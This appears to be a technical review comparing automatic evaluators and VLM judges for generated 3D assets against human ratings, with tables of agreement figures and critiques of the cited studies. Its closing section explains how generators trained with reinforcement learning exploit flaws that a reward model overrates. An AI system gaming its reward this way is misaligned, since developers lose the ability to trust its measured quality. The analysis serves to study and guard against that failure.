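The coherence formula, one of the five, measures how closely the vectors for an asset's colour views and normal maps align. If a smooth head has painted wrinkles, the colour views look like an old man and the normal maps like a smooth dummy, so their vectors should point in different directions, which lowers the score.

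The formula for plausibility is harder to defend because it measures how well the bare shape matches the prompt, and a corgi's body with four faces still resembles a corgi more than anything else. The formula has no term for repetition, so the encoder has to learn to penalize repeated faces (the Janus problem) from the votes. Those votes also cover other defects, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often 3DGen-Score catches repeated faces. A developer could test this by taking a few assets without defects, copying each one's face onto its back, and checking whether the scores fall.

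Training has two stages because CLIP was trained on few sets of four views and few normal maps. In the first stage, Zhang and colleagues adjust the visual encoders so that the pictures of an asset are close to its own prompt in the vector space and far from the prompts of other assets. Generated assets often match their prompts poorly, so the researchers add assets from two other collections, OmniObject3D and Cap3D, using each asset's caption as its text prompt and its front view as its image prompt.

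In the second stage, they train on the pairwise votes, with a loss like PickScore's for each criterion. They update only the scoring formulas and the last four layers of the visual encoders, and keep the prompt encoders fixed throughout. Each stage takes five hours on two A100 processors.

Most of the agreement comes from training on the votes, since leaving out the first stage lowered average agreement on the softmax measure only from 0.750 to 0.744. On the 130 pairs with assets from InstantMesh, the held-out generator, it fell from 0.780 to 0.758, too small a difference to show that the first stage helps with unfamiliar assets.

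### Explanations, camera positions and parts

Zhang and colleagues' other evaluator, 3DGen-Eval, is a VLM that writes a verdict and a reason for it. They built it on MV-LLaVA, an earlier model that describes and rates 3D assets from four colour views. MV-LLaVA was trained for both tasks on text generated by GPT-4V. 3DGen-Eval arranges the four views in a two-by-two grid and adds a grid of normal maps, mainly to catch shape defects.

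3DGen-Eval is trained on both human and machine labels. The visual encoder first learns to support captioning, using captions that GPT-4V wrote. The language model then learns to score single assets and compare pairs, with the human annotators' scores and votes as the correct answers. GPT-4V also wrote the explanations used in training, after the researchers gave it the human scores or votes and asked for reasons that would justify them. An explanation from 3DGen-Eval therefore imitates GPT-4V's justification of a human judgment. It may still point to a real flaw, but it isn't evidence of why people voted as they did.

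Reward3D, the reward model in *DreamReward* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024), starts from ImageReward and takes the prompt, the rendered views and the camera positions as input. A model could in principle use the camera positions to learn that a face belongs in the front view and not in the back one, provided that all the assets face the same way.

People supplied the labels by rating each asset from 1 to 6 on how well it fitted the prompt, its overall quality and its consistency between views. Ye and colleagues averaged the three ratings, ranked the assets for each prompt by that average, and trained on about 25,000 pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Averaging weakens the signal about consistency, because an asset rated 6, 6 and 2 beats one rated 4, 4 and 5. A good-looking corgi with two faces can therefore be the preferred asset in a training pair.

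Reward3D's training assets also came from one generator, MVDream, which produces several views at once to keep them consistent. MVDream probably made fewer Janus assets than other generators would have, which left Reward3D with fewer to learn from. Ye and colleagues show that Reward3D gives a low score to an asset with several faces, but a developer can't tell from one chosen example how often it would score such assets low.

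Hi3DEval (Zhao et al.) scores the geometry and texture of separate parts as well as the whole object. This is meant to catch local flaws that an overall score can miss, such as a badly formed hand on an otherwise good statue.

### Nine defects and 84 ways of asking

Each of these evaluators renders assets in one fixed way, so their results can't show which rendering choices matter. Zhao and colleagues, most of them at the game company Roblox, asked VLM judges whether each asset had any of nine defects. They kept the assets fixed and varied the VLM, camera positions, type of picture and instructions.

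Human labellers, who could rotate and enlarge the textured asset, supplied the reference answers. The table gives the share of 1,049 assets in which a majority of trained labellers found each defect. The last column gives Cohen's kappa between two 3D artists who wrote the labelling rules and separately checked 129 assets.

| Defect | Example or description | Share of assets | Kappa between experts |
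|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | a robot without the shield in the prompt | 16% | 0.38 |
| Wrong pose or placement | a bear on all fours that should be standing | 1% | 0.49 |
| Fused or incomplete parts | a dog's legs melted together | 42% | 0.42 |
| Extra geometry | a shapeless lump floating beside a boat | 11% | 0.57 |
| Poor form or surface | warped stairs | 30% | 0.38 |
| Noisy or blurred texture | grain where there should be detail | 51% | 0.36 |
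| Misplaced texture | colours on the wrong part | 49% | 0.28 |
| Baked lighting | shadows painted into the texture | 44% | 0.28 |
| Texture doesn't fit the prompt | the wrong colour or material | 37% | 0.32 |

Even the people who wrote the rules often disagreed about textures, so no judge can score very high on them.

Zhao and colleagues ran eight VLMs on 84 designs, covering every combination of three camera sets, seven visual inputs and four prompts. This took more than a million calls. The smallest camera set had six views, four around the asset and one each from directly above and below. The other two had 14 views each, either mostly in one level ring or spread over rings at several heights. The VLM received all the views of an asset as one grid picture. The visual inputs were colour alone, colour with one added channel (untextured shape, depth or normals), or one of those three channels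 without colour. The prompts ranged from one sentence per defect to a full set of rules with examples and a checklist to fill in.

They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no answers:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $FP$ count the judge's correct and false alarms, $TN$ the assets it correctly passed, and $FN$ the defects it missed. Suppose 16 of 100 assets lack a part, and the judge flags 20 assets, 7 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 78% and its MCC is 0.26, which is higher than most of the results in the study. A judge that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy, 84%, but its MCC and kappa would both be 0.

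The next table shows how far average MCC fell from the best option to the worst for each choice.

| What varied | Geometry defects | Texture defects |
|---|---|---|
| VLM | 0.169 | 0.117 |
| Visual input | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Camera set | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Prompt | 0.009 | 0.023 |

The choice of VLM mattered most by far, partly because the study included weak VLMs. The worst, Mistral Small 3.1 on geometry and Claude Haiku 4.5 on texture, were barely better than guessing. In an earlier round with five VLMs, the two best, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4, differed by only 0.007 on geometry, while the best and worst visual inputs differed by about 0.04. A developer who has already ruled out weak models may gain more from the choice of rendering than the table suggests.

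More views didn't help. Six colour views with the checklist came first for both geometry and texture, and on geometry they beat the 14-view level ring by 0.024, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.041. Zhao and colleagues picked this design as the best of 84 on the same 500 assets they used to calculate its lead, so the lead is probably somewhat too large. Still, a developer loses nothing by using only six views. Extra views may not help because all the views have to fit into one picture, so each added view leaves less of the VLM's attention, and perhaps less resolution, for the others.

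Individual VLMs differed from these averages, and a change of prompt or input that helped one sometimes hurt another. The exact ranking of the designs also depends on the generator. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with four of the VLMs on 358 assets from a different generator, TRELLIS. The rank correlation between the original and new rankings was 0.43 for geometry and 0.27 for texture, and the texture figure could be due to chance. The camera set again mattered least. For textures, the visual input mattered more than the VLM.

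### The case for normal maps

Zhang and colleagues include normal maps because, they say, these capture shape more accurately than colour pictures do. The argument is sensible, since a normal map can't show a wrinkle that is only painted on the surface. But they never tested it, as their experiments remove stages of training and always keep the normal maps.

One of Zhang and colleagues' own results suggests that 3DGen-Score may not depend much on what normal maps add. The vote collection 3DRewardDB supplies four colour views per asset and no normal maps, so they used another model, Metric3D, to estimate normals from the colour views. Such estimates can contain only what the colour views already imply, and a painted wrinkle may well appear in them as real geometry. Without real normal maps, 3DGen-Score still reached 0.716 on the softmax measure, close to the 0.725 on its own text-to-3D test.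 The comparison is loose, with 120 pairs and different criteria.

In 3D-DefectBench, adding normal maps or depth to the six colour views brought no clear gain. For textures, colour combined with normals was the worst input, and normals don't help to detect a blurred texture. The result on geometry is more surprising because Zhao and colleagues rendered the colour views under flat ambient light, which gives a surface the same brightness whichever way it faces. A bump without a painted outline is almost invisible in such a picture, so normals or depth should have helped a lot.

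There are three reasons not to treat this as a refutation. Zhao and colleagues note that their labellers looked at textured assets, so a judge that found a dent hidden by the texture would have scored lower for reporting it. Zhang and colleagues' annotators also watched videos of the normal maps and the bare shape, so they could vote against an asset with such a dent. The VLMs in 3D-DefectBench had no special training in reading normal maps, whereas 3DGen-Score has an encoder trained for them.

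In the earlier round, removing colour clearly hurt judgments of geometry, and the five best designs all included colour. After Zhao and colleagues had collected five votes for every asset and added three VLMs, two designs that showed only the untextured shape came second and third on geometry, with 0.152 and 0.151 against 0.156 for the winner. These differences are too small to rank the three designs. The later figures give little reason to think colour is necessary for judging shapes, though it is necessary for judging textures.

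Six colour views are a reasonable starting point for an off-the-shelf VLM. It is still unclear whether an evaluator trained on votes also needs normal maps. Retraining 3DGen-Score without them would be a simple way to measure how much they help, but that experiment is missing.

### Judges and labellers on the same defects

After settling on six colour views and the checklist, Zhao and colleagues compared 12 VLMs with people. They held out one person's answers, then scored both those answers and the VLMs' answers against the other people's. The table gives the average MCC.

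| Reference | Who is judged | Geometry | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | The other expert | 0.519 | 0.312 |
| One expert | Best VLM | 0.403 | 0.206 |
| Majority of four labellers | A fifth labeller | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Majority of four labellers | Best VLM | 0.259 | 0.219 |

People lead in all four comparisons, even though the "best VLM" scores are slightly inflated because the best of 12 models was chosen by its results on the test itself. GPT-6 Astra, which appeared after the main study, scored 0.301 on geometry and 0.169 on texture against majorities of five labellers. Zhao and colleagues say that this leaves the human lead unchanged, which seems right for texture. The data don't show whether people or Astra are better on geometry, because Astra's interval of 0.253 to 0.347 includes the fifth labeller's 0.316 and the two figures come from different sets of assets.

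The judges use the pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.206 on geometry with the pictures and the prompt, 0.197 with the pictures alone and 0.054 with no pictures. The judges' errors vary by type of defect. Averaged over the 12 VLMs, a majority of labellers agreed with only 14% of the judges' reports of missing parts. For noisy or blurred textures, 89% of the reports were correct, but the judges missed 69% of the cases. Unlike the judges, the labellers could zoom in on a blurred texture, which may explain some of the misses.

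Serious defects were only a little easier to catch. The judges flagged 36% of all defects and 43% of those that most labellers had marked as major (leaving out noisy textures, which had no severity rating). A developer who relied on an average judge from this group to stop badly broken assets would let more than half through. The paper's text states that a VLM catches roughly nine-tenths of the major defects, but its table contradicts this.

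Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the judges could identify which of two generators produced more of each defect. On 462 shared prompts, people found a significant difference for six of the nine defects. GPT-5.4's results were in the same direction as people's for five of the six, and its difference was significant for four. Mistral Small's results were in the opposite direction for all six.

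### Choices to fix and report

Developers should report the camera positions they used to show an asset to an evaluator, as well as the number of views. The six-view set in 3D-DefectBench has cameras at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° around the asset, level with its centre, and one each directly above and below. A set that starts at 0° would show a forward-facing character's face straight on instead of at an angle. Developers should also report how they combine the views, since averaging them, judging them together in a grid, and counting a defect if any view shows it can give three different verdicts. Zhao and colleagues wrote the last rule into their prompt. It catches defects visible from only one side, but each added view is another chance for a false alarm.

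Lighting determines which defects are visible. Under flat light, any shadow must come from the texture, so baked lighting is easier to recognise, but shallow dents disappear and the evaluator can't see how a metal surface reflects a lamp. Light from one side reveals the dents but makes baked shadows harder to tell from real ones. Rendering the asset twice, lit from opposite sides, would expose the baked shadows, because they stay in place when the light moves.

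Zhao and colleagues rendered each view at 512 by 512 pixels with a small margin, so the widest part of an object covered about 465 pixels. A detail one-hundredth of that width, such as a button on a coat, covers fewer than five. A VLM may also shrink a large grid before reading it, so the final size is more informative than the rendered size. The background was always black, which can hide the outline of a dark object such as a tyre. The study didn't vary lighting, background or resolution, so the small effects of camera set and visual input don't mean that rendering hardly matters in general.

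The channels also need to be defined. A normal map stores the direction $n$ a surface faces as a colour, usually $255 \times (0.5\,n + 0.5)$ for each of the three components. If the directions are relative to the camera, as in 3D-DefectBench, a surface that faces the camera is light blue in every view. If they are relative to the asset, each surface keeps the same colour in every view, which might help an evaluator match views. 3D-DefectBench scales depth separately for each view, from white at the nearest visible point to black at the farthest, so the same grey can mean different distances in two views of one asset.

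Assets from every generator in a comparison should also be rendered the same way. Zhang and colleagues used a generator's own colour and normal renderings where it could produce them, and otherwise converted the asset to a mesh and rendered that. This was practical for 19 generators that store their assets in different ways, but an evaluator trained on these pictures may have learned to score assets partly by which renderer was used.

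A developer can measure how much any of these choices matters by rendering the same pairs twice, changing only that choice (the background, for example), and counting the verdicts that flip. When a pair's verdict flips, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so if 10% of the pairs flip, accuracy averaged over the two backgrounds can't exceed 95%. The developer needs human votes only to find out which background gives more accurate verdicts.

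## Agreement with people on 3D assets

Automatic evaluators rank 3D generators roughly as people do when the generators differ a lot. They are much less reliable on single assets. The evidence comes from tests with different generators, raters and measures, so few of the figures are directly comparable.

### GPT-4V and 20 graduate students

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Human-Aligned Evaluator for Text-to-3D Generation* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GPTEval3D, which uses GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, to compare pairs of 3D assets. GPT-4V is given one large picture with colour views and normal maps of both assets, and picks the better asset on each of five criteria, nearly the same five that 3DGen-Bench later used. Because GPT-4V's answers vary between runs, GPTEval3D repeats the comparison with small changes, such as a different number of views, and combines the answers.

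To test the method, the team paired 13 text-to-3D generators in every combination, with three prompts per pairing. Twenty graduate students with a background in computer graphics served as experts, and three of them judged each of the 234 comparisons. A verdict from GPT-4V had a 78.9% chance of matching an expert's, averaged over the criteria. The LAION aesthetic predictor came second with 76.9%, ahead of PickScore with 72.0% and CLIP with 69.3%. (3DGen-Bench later adopted this measure, and the scale of the scores may distort these figures too.)

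The aesthetic predictor matched the experts on prompt alignment 79.8% of the time, even though it doesn't take the prompt as input. That is almost as often as GPT-4V (81.0%) and more often than CLIP (72.6%) or PickScore (73.5%), which both use the prompt. One likely reason is that the generators of 2023 often failed outright. A shapeless asset looks bad and fits no prompt, so experts judging alignment may mostly have picked whichever asset had a recognizable shape.

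The study also suggests a rough limit on how closely any evaluator can match human votes. Cohen's kappa was above 0.53 between experts but barely reached 0.3 among 53 ordinary users, even though they had seen example comparisons and completed a short training session. If both assets win equally often and few people answer that they can't tell, these values correspond to agreement of about 77% and 65%. If raters' errors are also independent, even a perfect evaluator would match one expert's vote only about 86% of the time and one ordinary user's vote about 77% of the time. Wu and colleagues suspect that ordinary users struggled with terms such as "texture" and "geometry". If so, part of the noise comes from the questions, and simply asking "which do you prefer?" might reduce it.

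GPT-4V's judgments also depended on the layout of the picture. Swapping the vertical positions of the colour views and the normal maps increased its mismatch with the experts on all five criteria. For texture, the mismatch rose from 0.44 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Developers continued to use GPTEval3D even after newer VLMs overtook GPT-4V. *Vision-Language Models as Differentiable Semantic and Spatial Rewards for Text-to-3D Generation* (2025) reports that its generator beat all the others in its comparison on every GPTEval3D criterion. A VLM had also guided that generator, so only human votes would show how much of its lead is visible to people.

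### 3DGen-Bench's comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared more evaluators, using votes on prompts kept out of training. The table gives averages over their five criteria. The pairwise columns use their softmax measure, which makes an evaluator look worse if its scores are close together. The Kendall's tau columns depend only on how each evaluator ranks the generators.

| Evaluator | Text-to-3D pairs | Image-to-3D pairs | Text-to-3D tau | Image-to-3D tau |
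|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DGen-Score | 0.725 | 0.767 | 0.711 | 0.856 |
| 3DGen-Eval | 0.672 | 0.731 | 0.667 | 0.744 |
| GPTEval3D | 0.677 | 0.670 | 0.622 | 0.600 |
| CLIP | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.635 | 0.210 |
| PickScore | 0.645 | – | 0.422 | – |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.505 | – | 0.478 | – |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 0.535 | 0.560 | 0.422 | 0.513 |

3DGen-Score leads in every column. GPTEval3D's agreement on text-to-3D pairs is 0.677, well below the 0.789 in its own study. The generators and raters were different, and limits on access to GPT-4V kept its test to 40 objects, so the drop has several possible causes. (Its 0.670 on image-to-3D pairs is probably a slip, since its figures for the five criteria average 0.690.)

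The image reward models HPSv2.1 and PickScore both started as CLIP models, but they rank text-to-3D generators slightly worse than plain CLIP does. Of the 36 generator pairs, CLIP orders about 29 correctly, HPSv2.1 27 and PickScore 26. These results give no evidence that training on people's votes on images helps a model judge 3D assets.

PickScore may be ranking the generators by looks alone. Its tau matches the aesthetic predictor's to three decimal places on all five criteria. Unless this is a copying error, the two models probably rank all nine generators in the same order, and the aesthetic predictor does not use the prompt. HPSv2.1's tau values differ from theirs by the amount that swapping two adjacent generators in the ranking would produce.

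3DGen-Score's lead over CLIP in ranking text-to-3D generators is also small, between one and two pairs out of 36. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues give CLIP a tau of 0.711 on text-to-3D, which is higher than in their main comparison, and don't explain the difference. The higher figure equals 3DGen-Score's tau in the main comparison. So a developer may not need a model trained on 3D votes to rank text-to-3D generators.

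For image-to-3D generators, training on human preferences clearly improves agreement with people. 3DGen-Score orders about 72 of the 78 generator pairs as people do, while CLIP orders only 47 that way and chance would give 39. CLIP here measures how closely an asset's rendered views resemble the prompt photo. This measure may partly reward the wrong thing, because the back of a good asset shouldn't look like a photo of its front.

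Zhang and colleagues also trained a simpler model, 3DGen-SP, on the annotators' scores. It rates each asset alone, so a developer can rank twenty generators without comparing every pair. It still reached a tau of 0.767 for text-to-3D and 0.802 for image-to-3D.

### Results by criterion

Prompt alignment is 3DGen-Score's weakest criterion in all four main columns below. The last column covers pairs that include an asset from InstantMesh, the generator that Zhang and colleagues kept out of training.

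| Criterion | Text-to-3D pairs | Image-to-3D pairs | Text-to-3D tau | Image-to-3D tau | InstantMesh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry plausibility | 0.729 | 0.777 | 0.667 | 0.897 | 0.754 |
| Geometry details | 0.707 | 0.768 | 0.556 | 0.872 | 0.741 |
| Texture quality | 0.760 | 0.778 | 0.889 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Geometry-texture coherence | 0.764 | 0.798 | 0.944 | 0.923 | 0.765 |
| Prompt-asset alignment | 0.667 | 0.712 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.815 |

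3DGen-Score is built on CLIP, which probably explains part of its weakness on alignment. Of the 510 text prompts, 147 specify a number of objects and another 73 specify a spatial relation. In tests with images, CLIP-based reward models do little better than guessing on both, and 3DGen-Score's training doesn't specifically target either.

The generators also differ less on alignment, which makes the votes harder to predict. In the human ranking for text-to-3D, eight of the nine generators lie within 178 Elo points on alignment, so the best of the eight should beat the worst 74% of the time. On texture, the eight best span 380 points, which implies a 90% win rate for the best over the worst. Ties may matter too. Zhang and colleagues code a tie as 0.5 in training, and if they did the same in the test, every tie would count as 0.5 in the average whatever the evaluator predicted. People are probably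 more likely to call a tie when both assets show what the prompt asked for. Splitting the published votes by type of prompt could separate these explanations.

The spread in quality between generators may also explain why agreement is higher for image-to-3D. The human Elo scores of the image-to-3D generators span 758 points, compared with 396 for text-to-3D. With a gap that large, the best generator should beat the worst about 99% of the time, and a reward model can more easily agree with people when many pairs are so lopsided. Zhang and colleagues suggest other reasons, namely that 3DGen-Score had more training data for image-to-3D and that matching text with images introduces biases.

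### An unseen generator and an outside dataset

3DGen-Score's 0.780 on InstantMesh pairs suggests that it can judge assets from a generator absent from its training data. The test may have been easy, though. CLIP, which was not trained on votes, rose from 0.531 on the main image-to-3D test to 0.698 on these pairs, and GPTEval3D reached 0.763. InstantMesh was newer than the 13 generators it was compared with. If it made the better asset in most pairs, an evaluator could score well by recognising its higher quality, without having to judge closely matched assets. Alignment, the weakest criterion elsewhere, is the second strongest here, which also suggests that the pairs were easy to judge.

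The outside dataset, 3DRewardDB, contains the ratings used to train the reward model Reward3D. On 120 pairs from it, 3DGen-Score scored 0.716, GPTEval3D 0.676, HPSv2.1 0.675 and CLIP 0.671. With so few pairs, 3DGen-Score's four-point lead could be due to chance. 3DGen-Eval scored 0.576, compared with 0.672 on its own text-to-3D test. Zhang and colleagues recommend 3DGen-Eval for detailed analysis of single assets because its output includes explanations, but on this evidence its judgments don't match labels from other datasets well.

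### Ratings from 1 to 3

A developer who filters the output of one generator needs judgments of single assets. In *DB-3DME*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 2,619 meshes made with successive versions of one generator at Roblox. The prompts follow what users of a large online platform ask for, such as household items, animals and vehicles. People rated each mesh from 1 to 3 on geometry and on adherence to the prompt. The VLM judges received 24 views of each mesh in one grid and used the same scale.

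The table gives the Pearson correlation with the human ratings. For each VLM without fine-tuning, it shows the better result from two prompts, one that asked only for ratings and one that also asked for reasons. The last two columns cover the 524 meshes that Jia and colleagues held out to test a model they had fine-tuned on the rest.

| Evaluator | Geometry, all | Adherence, all | Geometry, held-out | Adherence, held-out |
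|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.07 | 0.23 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | – | 0.59 | 0.58 |

More reasoning effort did not improve the VLMs' agreement with people on geometry and improved it only slightly on prompt adherence. Asking the VLMs for reasons also barely helped. Jia and colleagues conclude that the VLMs are limited by their visual perception, which fits with their greater difficulty on geometry, where the prompt doesn't help them judge.

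The same VLMs look even weaker when judged by exact matches. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human geometry rating on 43% of the held-out meshes, while one of the team's failed variants matched it on 46%, despite a correlation of only 0.01. That variant was also within one point of the human rating 99.6% of the time, which a model could achieve by answering "2" almost every time. On this scale, then, neither an exact match rate between 40% and 50% nor a high share of ratings within one point is evidence of judgment.

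Fine-tuning raised the small Qwen model's correlation on geometry from 0.25 to 0.59 and brought its exact match rate to 62%. On prompt adherence, its correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.54 for GPT-5, and its exact match rate was 69.5%, compared with 67.9%. These differences are too small to show which model is better with only 524 meshes. The best version adapted only the VLM's image encoder and left the language model unchanged.

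A further experiment suggests that passing the image encoder's output through the language model makes geometry harder to judge. Jia and colleagues fitted a linear score for geometry directly to the encoder's output, without changing the encoder. The correlation, averaged over 200 random splits of the data, was 0.47. It dropped to 0.34 when they passed the same output through the language model before fitting the score. The correlation also dropped with three other Qwen models. A developer with about two thousand ratings could therefore judge geometry better with a linear score than by prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least for meshes from the same source.

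That last condition matters because the training and test meshes all came from one source and its raters. Jia and colleagues call their scale reliable but give no figure for agreement between raters. Zhao and colleagues point out that low agreement between a judge and reference labels can reflect weak labels as well as a weak judge. If two raters' scores correlate at $\rho$ and their errors are independent, even a perfect judge can't be expected to correlate with one rater at more than $\sqrt{\rho}$. The fine-tuned model's 0.59 would be quite close to the limit of 0.71 if $\rho$ were 0.5, but well below the limit of 0.89 if $\rho$ were 0.8.

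DB-3DME also has only one mesh per prompt. It can show whether a judge tells good meshes from bad ones across prompts, but not whether the judge can pick the best of several meshes for the same prompt, which a filter has to do.

### Two judges that agree with each other

Asaria and colleagues used no human labels. They took photographs of 60 objects and had two generators, Stable Fast 3D and TripoSR, make a mesh from each. They made a damaged copy of every mesh by deleting some of its faces. Two small open VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, compared the meshes in pairs. After the researchers removed the roughly 26% of verdicts that changed with the order of the meshes, the two models agreed with each other on 83% of 120 pairs. No human checked these verdicts, so the figure doesn't measure agreement with people.

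The study also tested whether its mesh validity score could replace the judges. The score matched InternVL3-8B's verdict on 62% of pairs overall, but agreement varied greatly with the type of pair.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Validity score matches the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged meshes from the two generators | 43 | 91% |
| TripoSR mesh and its damaged copy | 50 | 80% |
| Other pairs across the two generators | 119 | 53% |
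| Stable Fast 3D mesh and its damaged copy | 50 | 40% |

Asaria and colleagues attribute this to how visible the defects are. The score agrees with the judge on TripoSR's meshes, which are closed, so missing faces show up as holes. Agreement falls to chance on the more ambiguous pairs across generators. CLIP similarity was at chance overall, with 48% agreement.

The validity score's 91% agreement with the judge is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge preferred TripoSR to Stable Fast 3D in 91% of the undamaged pairs, so a rule that always picked TripoSR would have agreed with the judge just as often. The validity score favours closed meshes and may have done little more than pick TripoSR.

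The pairs with damaged copies have a right answer, since deleting faces doesn't improve a mesh. The judge picked the intact mesh in 80% of the TripoSR pairs and 40% of the Stable Fast 3D pairs, even after the researchers had discarded its unstable verdicts. The 40% figure is consistent with guessing. The deleted faces were hard to see in these small pictures of open meshes, so better pictures might help.

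Ebert's 3D Arena ranks the same two generators by people's votes, giving Stable Fast 3D an Elo score of 1190 and TripoSR 1089. The gap implies that voters would prefer Stable Fast 3D about 64% of the time, whereas the VLM judge preferred it 9% of the time. This isn't a direct test of the judge, because 3D Arena used other input images, displayed the meshes differently and let voters rotate them. The difference is still a good reason not to treat agreement between two VLMs as agreement with people.

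### What 3D Arena's voters favoured

In Ebert's vote-weighted average, Gaussian splats are 16.6 Elo points ahead of meshes, which corresponds to a win rate of 52%. Only three of the 19 systems produce splats, and they rank first, second and sixteenth. The sixteenth-ranked system received most of the votes on splats, which pulled their average down. With so few systems, the average reflects those three more than the format.

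TRELLIS allows a cleaner comparison because it can produce either a splat or a mesh. The splat version is rated 78 points higher, which predicts that voters will prefer it 61% of the time. But splats look brighter on the site, so the advantage may come from the display as much as from the format.

Texture had a larger effect. Generators with textured output average 144 points more than those without, which implies a 70% win rate. The two groups contain different generators, so texture may not explain the whole gap. Hi3DGen makes untextured meshes and still ranks above several generators that add texture, including Stable Fast 3D and TripoSR.

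The result for IM-MA is the most worrying for anyone who has to edit or animate the assets. IM-MA takes a mesh from InstantMesh and rebuilds it with a cleaner structure, which is what animators ask for. Yet it ranks eighteenth with an Elo score of 1016, compared with 1278 for InstantMesh, so voters should prefer the original about 82% of the time. The rebuilt meshes mostly have fewer than 1,000 polygons, while the median for all the meshes Ebert analysed is about 64,000. Voters may have disliked the loss of visible detail without having any view on the structure.

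Ebert attributes these preferences to quick judgment, because people take in colour and brightness almost at once but have to look deliberately to assess structure. He bases this on general psychology research and doesn't report how long voters looked or whether they opened the wireframe view, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

### Usefulness to an artist

Votes on an asset's looks are a poor guide to whether an artist can work with it. To animate a character, an artist needs polygons that follow its shape, so that an elbow bends without creasing the whole arm. Splats have no polygons, and much existing software for editing and animation can't handle them. In the TRELLIS comparison, voters preferred the splat version, which is harder for an artist to use. That preference is reasonable if the asset only has to look good on a web page.

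The votes behind the automatic evaluators also don't cover how an asset's polygons are arranged. 3DGen-Bench's annotators watched videos of the assets, and none of their five criteria covers this arrangement. Jia and colleagues' raters judged overall shape and fit to the prompt. An evaluator that reproduced either set of ratings perfectly could still give the higher score to a mesh that an animator would have to rebuild from scratch.

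Mesh statistics only partly show whether an asset is suitable for animation, because a closed mesh with a reasonable number of polygons can still bend badly. None of the studies here checked whether any score predicts how many minutes an artist needs to prepare an asset for animation. A studio could check this by timing artists on a random sample of assets.

### Ranking, screening and choosing

The figures support using 3DGen-Score to rank generators that are far apart in quality. The order of closer generators can change considerably between two sets of results on the same generators. GPTEval3D and Zhang and colleagues' annotators both ranked MVDream first, but GPTEval3D placed Latent-NeRF second out of 13, about 200 Elo points above DreamFusion, while the annotators placed it 26 points below DreamFusion. The studies used different prompts, which may explain some of the reversal. A developer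 can use 3DGen-Score to drop the clearly worse generators and then collect human votes on the rest.

VLM judges can screen for gross defects only as a first pass. In a companion study, *Judging to Improve*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) compared meshes made from clean rendered images of furniture with meshes made from degraded versions of those images. They report that InternVL3-8B preferred the better mesh 83% to 100% of the time, but their table also lists 50% for medium degradation, and all of these figures come from eight objects. The judge also missed obvious holes when it was shown pictures of splats, until the researchers switched to normal maps of the mesh. On DB-3DME, Gemini 2.5 Pro's geometry ratings were two points off for about 11% of meshes, meaning it gave the top rating to a mesh people had rated lowest, or the reverse. On 3D-DefectBench, an average VLM judge missed more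 than half of the major defects. These results suggest that a judge can reduce the number of broken assets, but that people still have to inspect whatever the developer ships.

Very little evidence supports letting an evaluator choose between two good assets. 3DGen-Bench always compared assets from different generators. The 120 pairs from 3DRewardDB may be a closer test of this, because Reward3D's training assets all came from MVDream, although Zhang and colleagues list five generators for the dataset. If many of those pairs share a generator, 3DGen-Score's 0.716 is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't measure how well the evaluator chooses when both assets are good.

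*Judging to Improve* tested a VLM judge on 3D assets. The researchers used TRELLIS to make pairs of furniture meshes, each pair from the same rendered image, and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to compare them. In 15 of 16 pairs, the verdict changed when the order was reversed. Asaria and colleagues take this to mean that the meshes were equally good and describe a flip rate near 100% as random, but random verdicts would flip only half the time. A judge that flips in 15 of 16 pairs is choosing almost entirely by position, and it could do so even where people would see a difference. If a developer kept only the stable verdicts and sent the rest to human voters, people would still have to decide about 94 of every 100 pairs.

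## How generators exploit the reward models they are trained on

Tests of a reward model's agreement with human raters use outputs from generators that were not optimised for its score. Training a generator on the reward model shifts it towards outputs that the reward model overrates, which may have been rare or absent in the test.

Suppose one image in 10,000 has a flaw that a reward model wrongly rewards, scoring the image 1 point above all the others. A test of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 images, so it has an 82% chance of including no such image. If it includes one, the error lowers pairwise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The developer would have no reason to distrust the reward model. How common the flaw becomes afterwards depends on how the developer uses the scores.

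### Filtering, reinforcement learning and gradients

Filtering puts the least optimization pressure on the reward model. Suppose about one image in 10,000 has a flaw that the reward model scores above everything else. If the developer keeps the best of 100 images for each prompt, a flawed image wins whenever one appears, which is for about one prompt in 100. Keeping the best of n images can make any kind of image at most n times as common.

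Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. With a penalty for drift at price $\beta$, the generator that maximises the objective produces each image with probability

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

At a penalty of 0.2, the flawed image becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely relative to the others, and 1.5% of outputs have the flaw. At a penalty of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and 69% of outputs have it. A real training run may stop well short of this optimum, but a modest reduction in the penalty can still make a rare flaw appear in most outputs.

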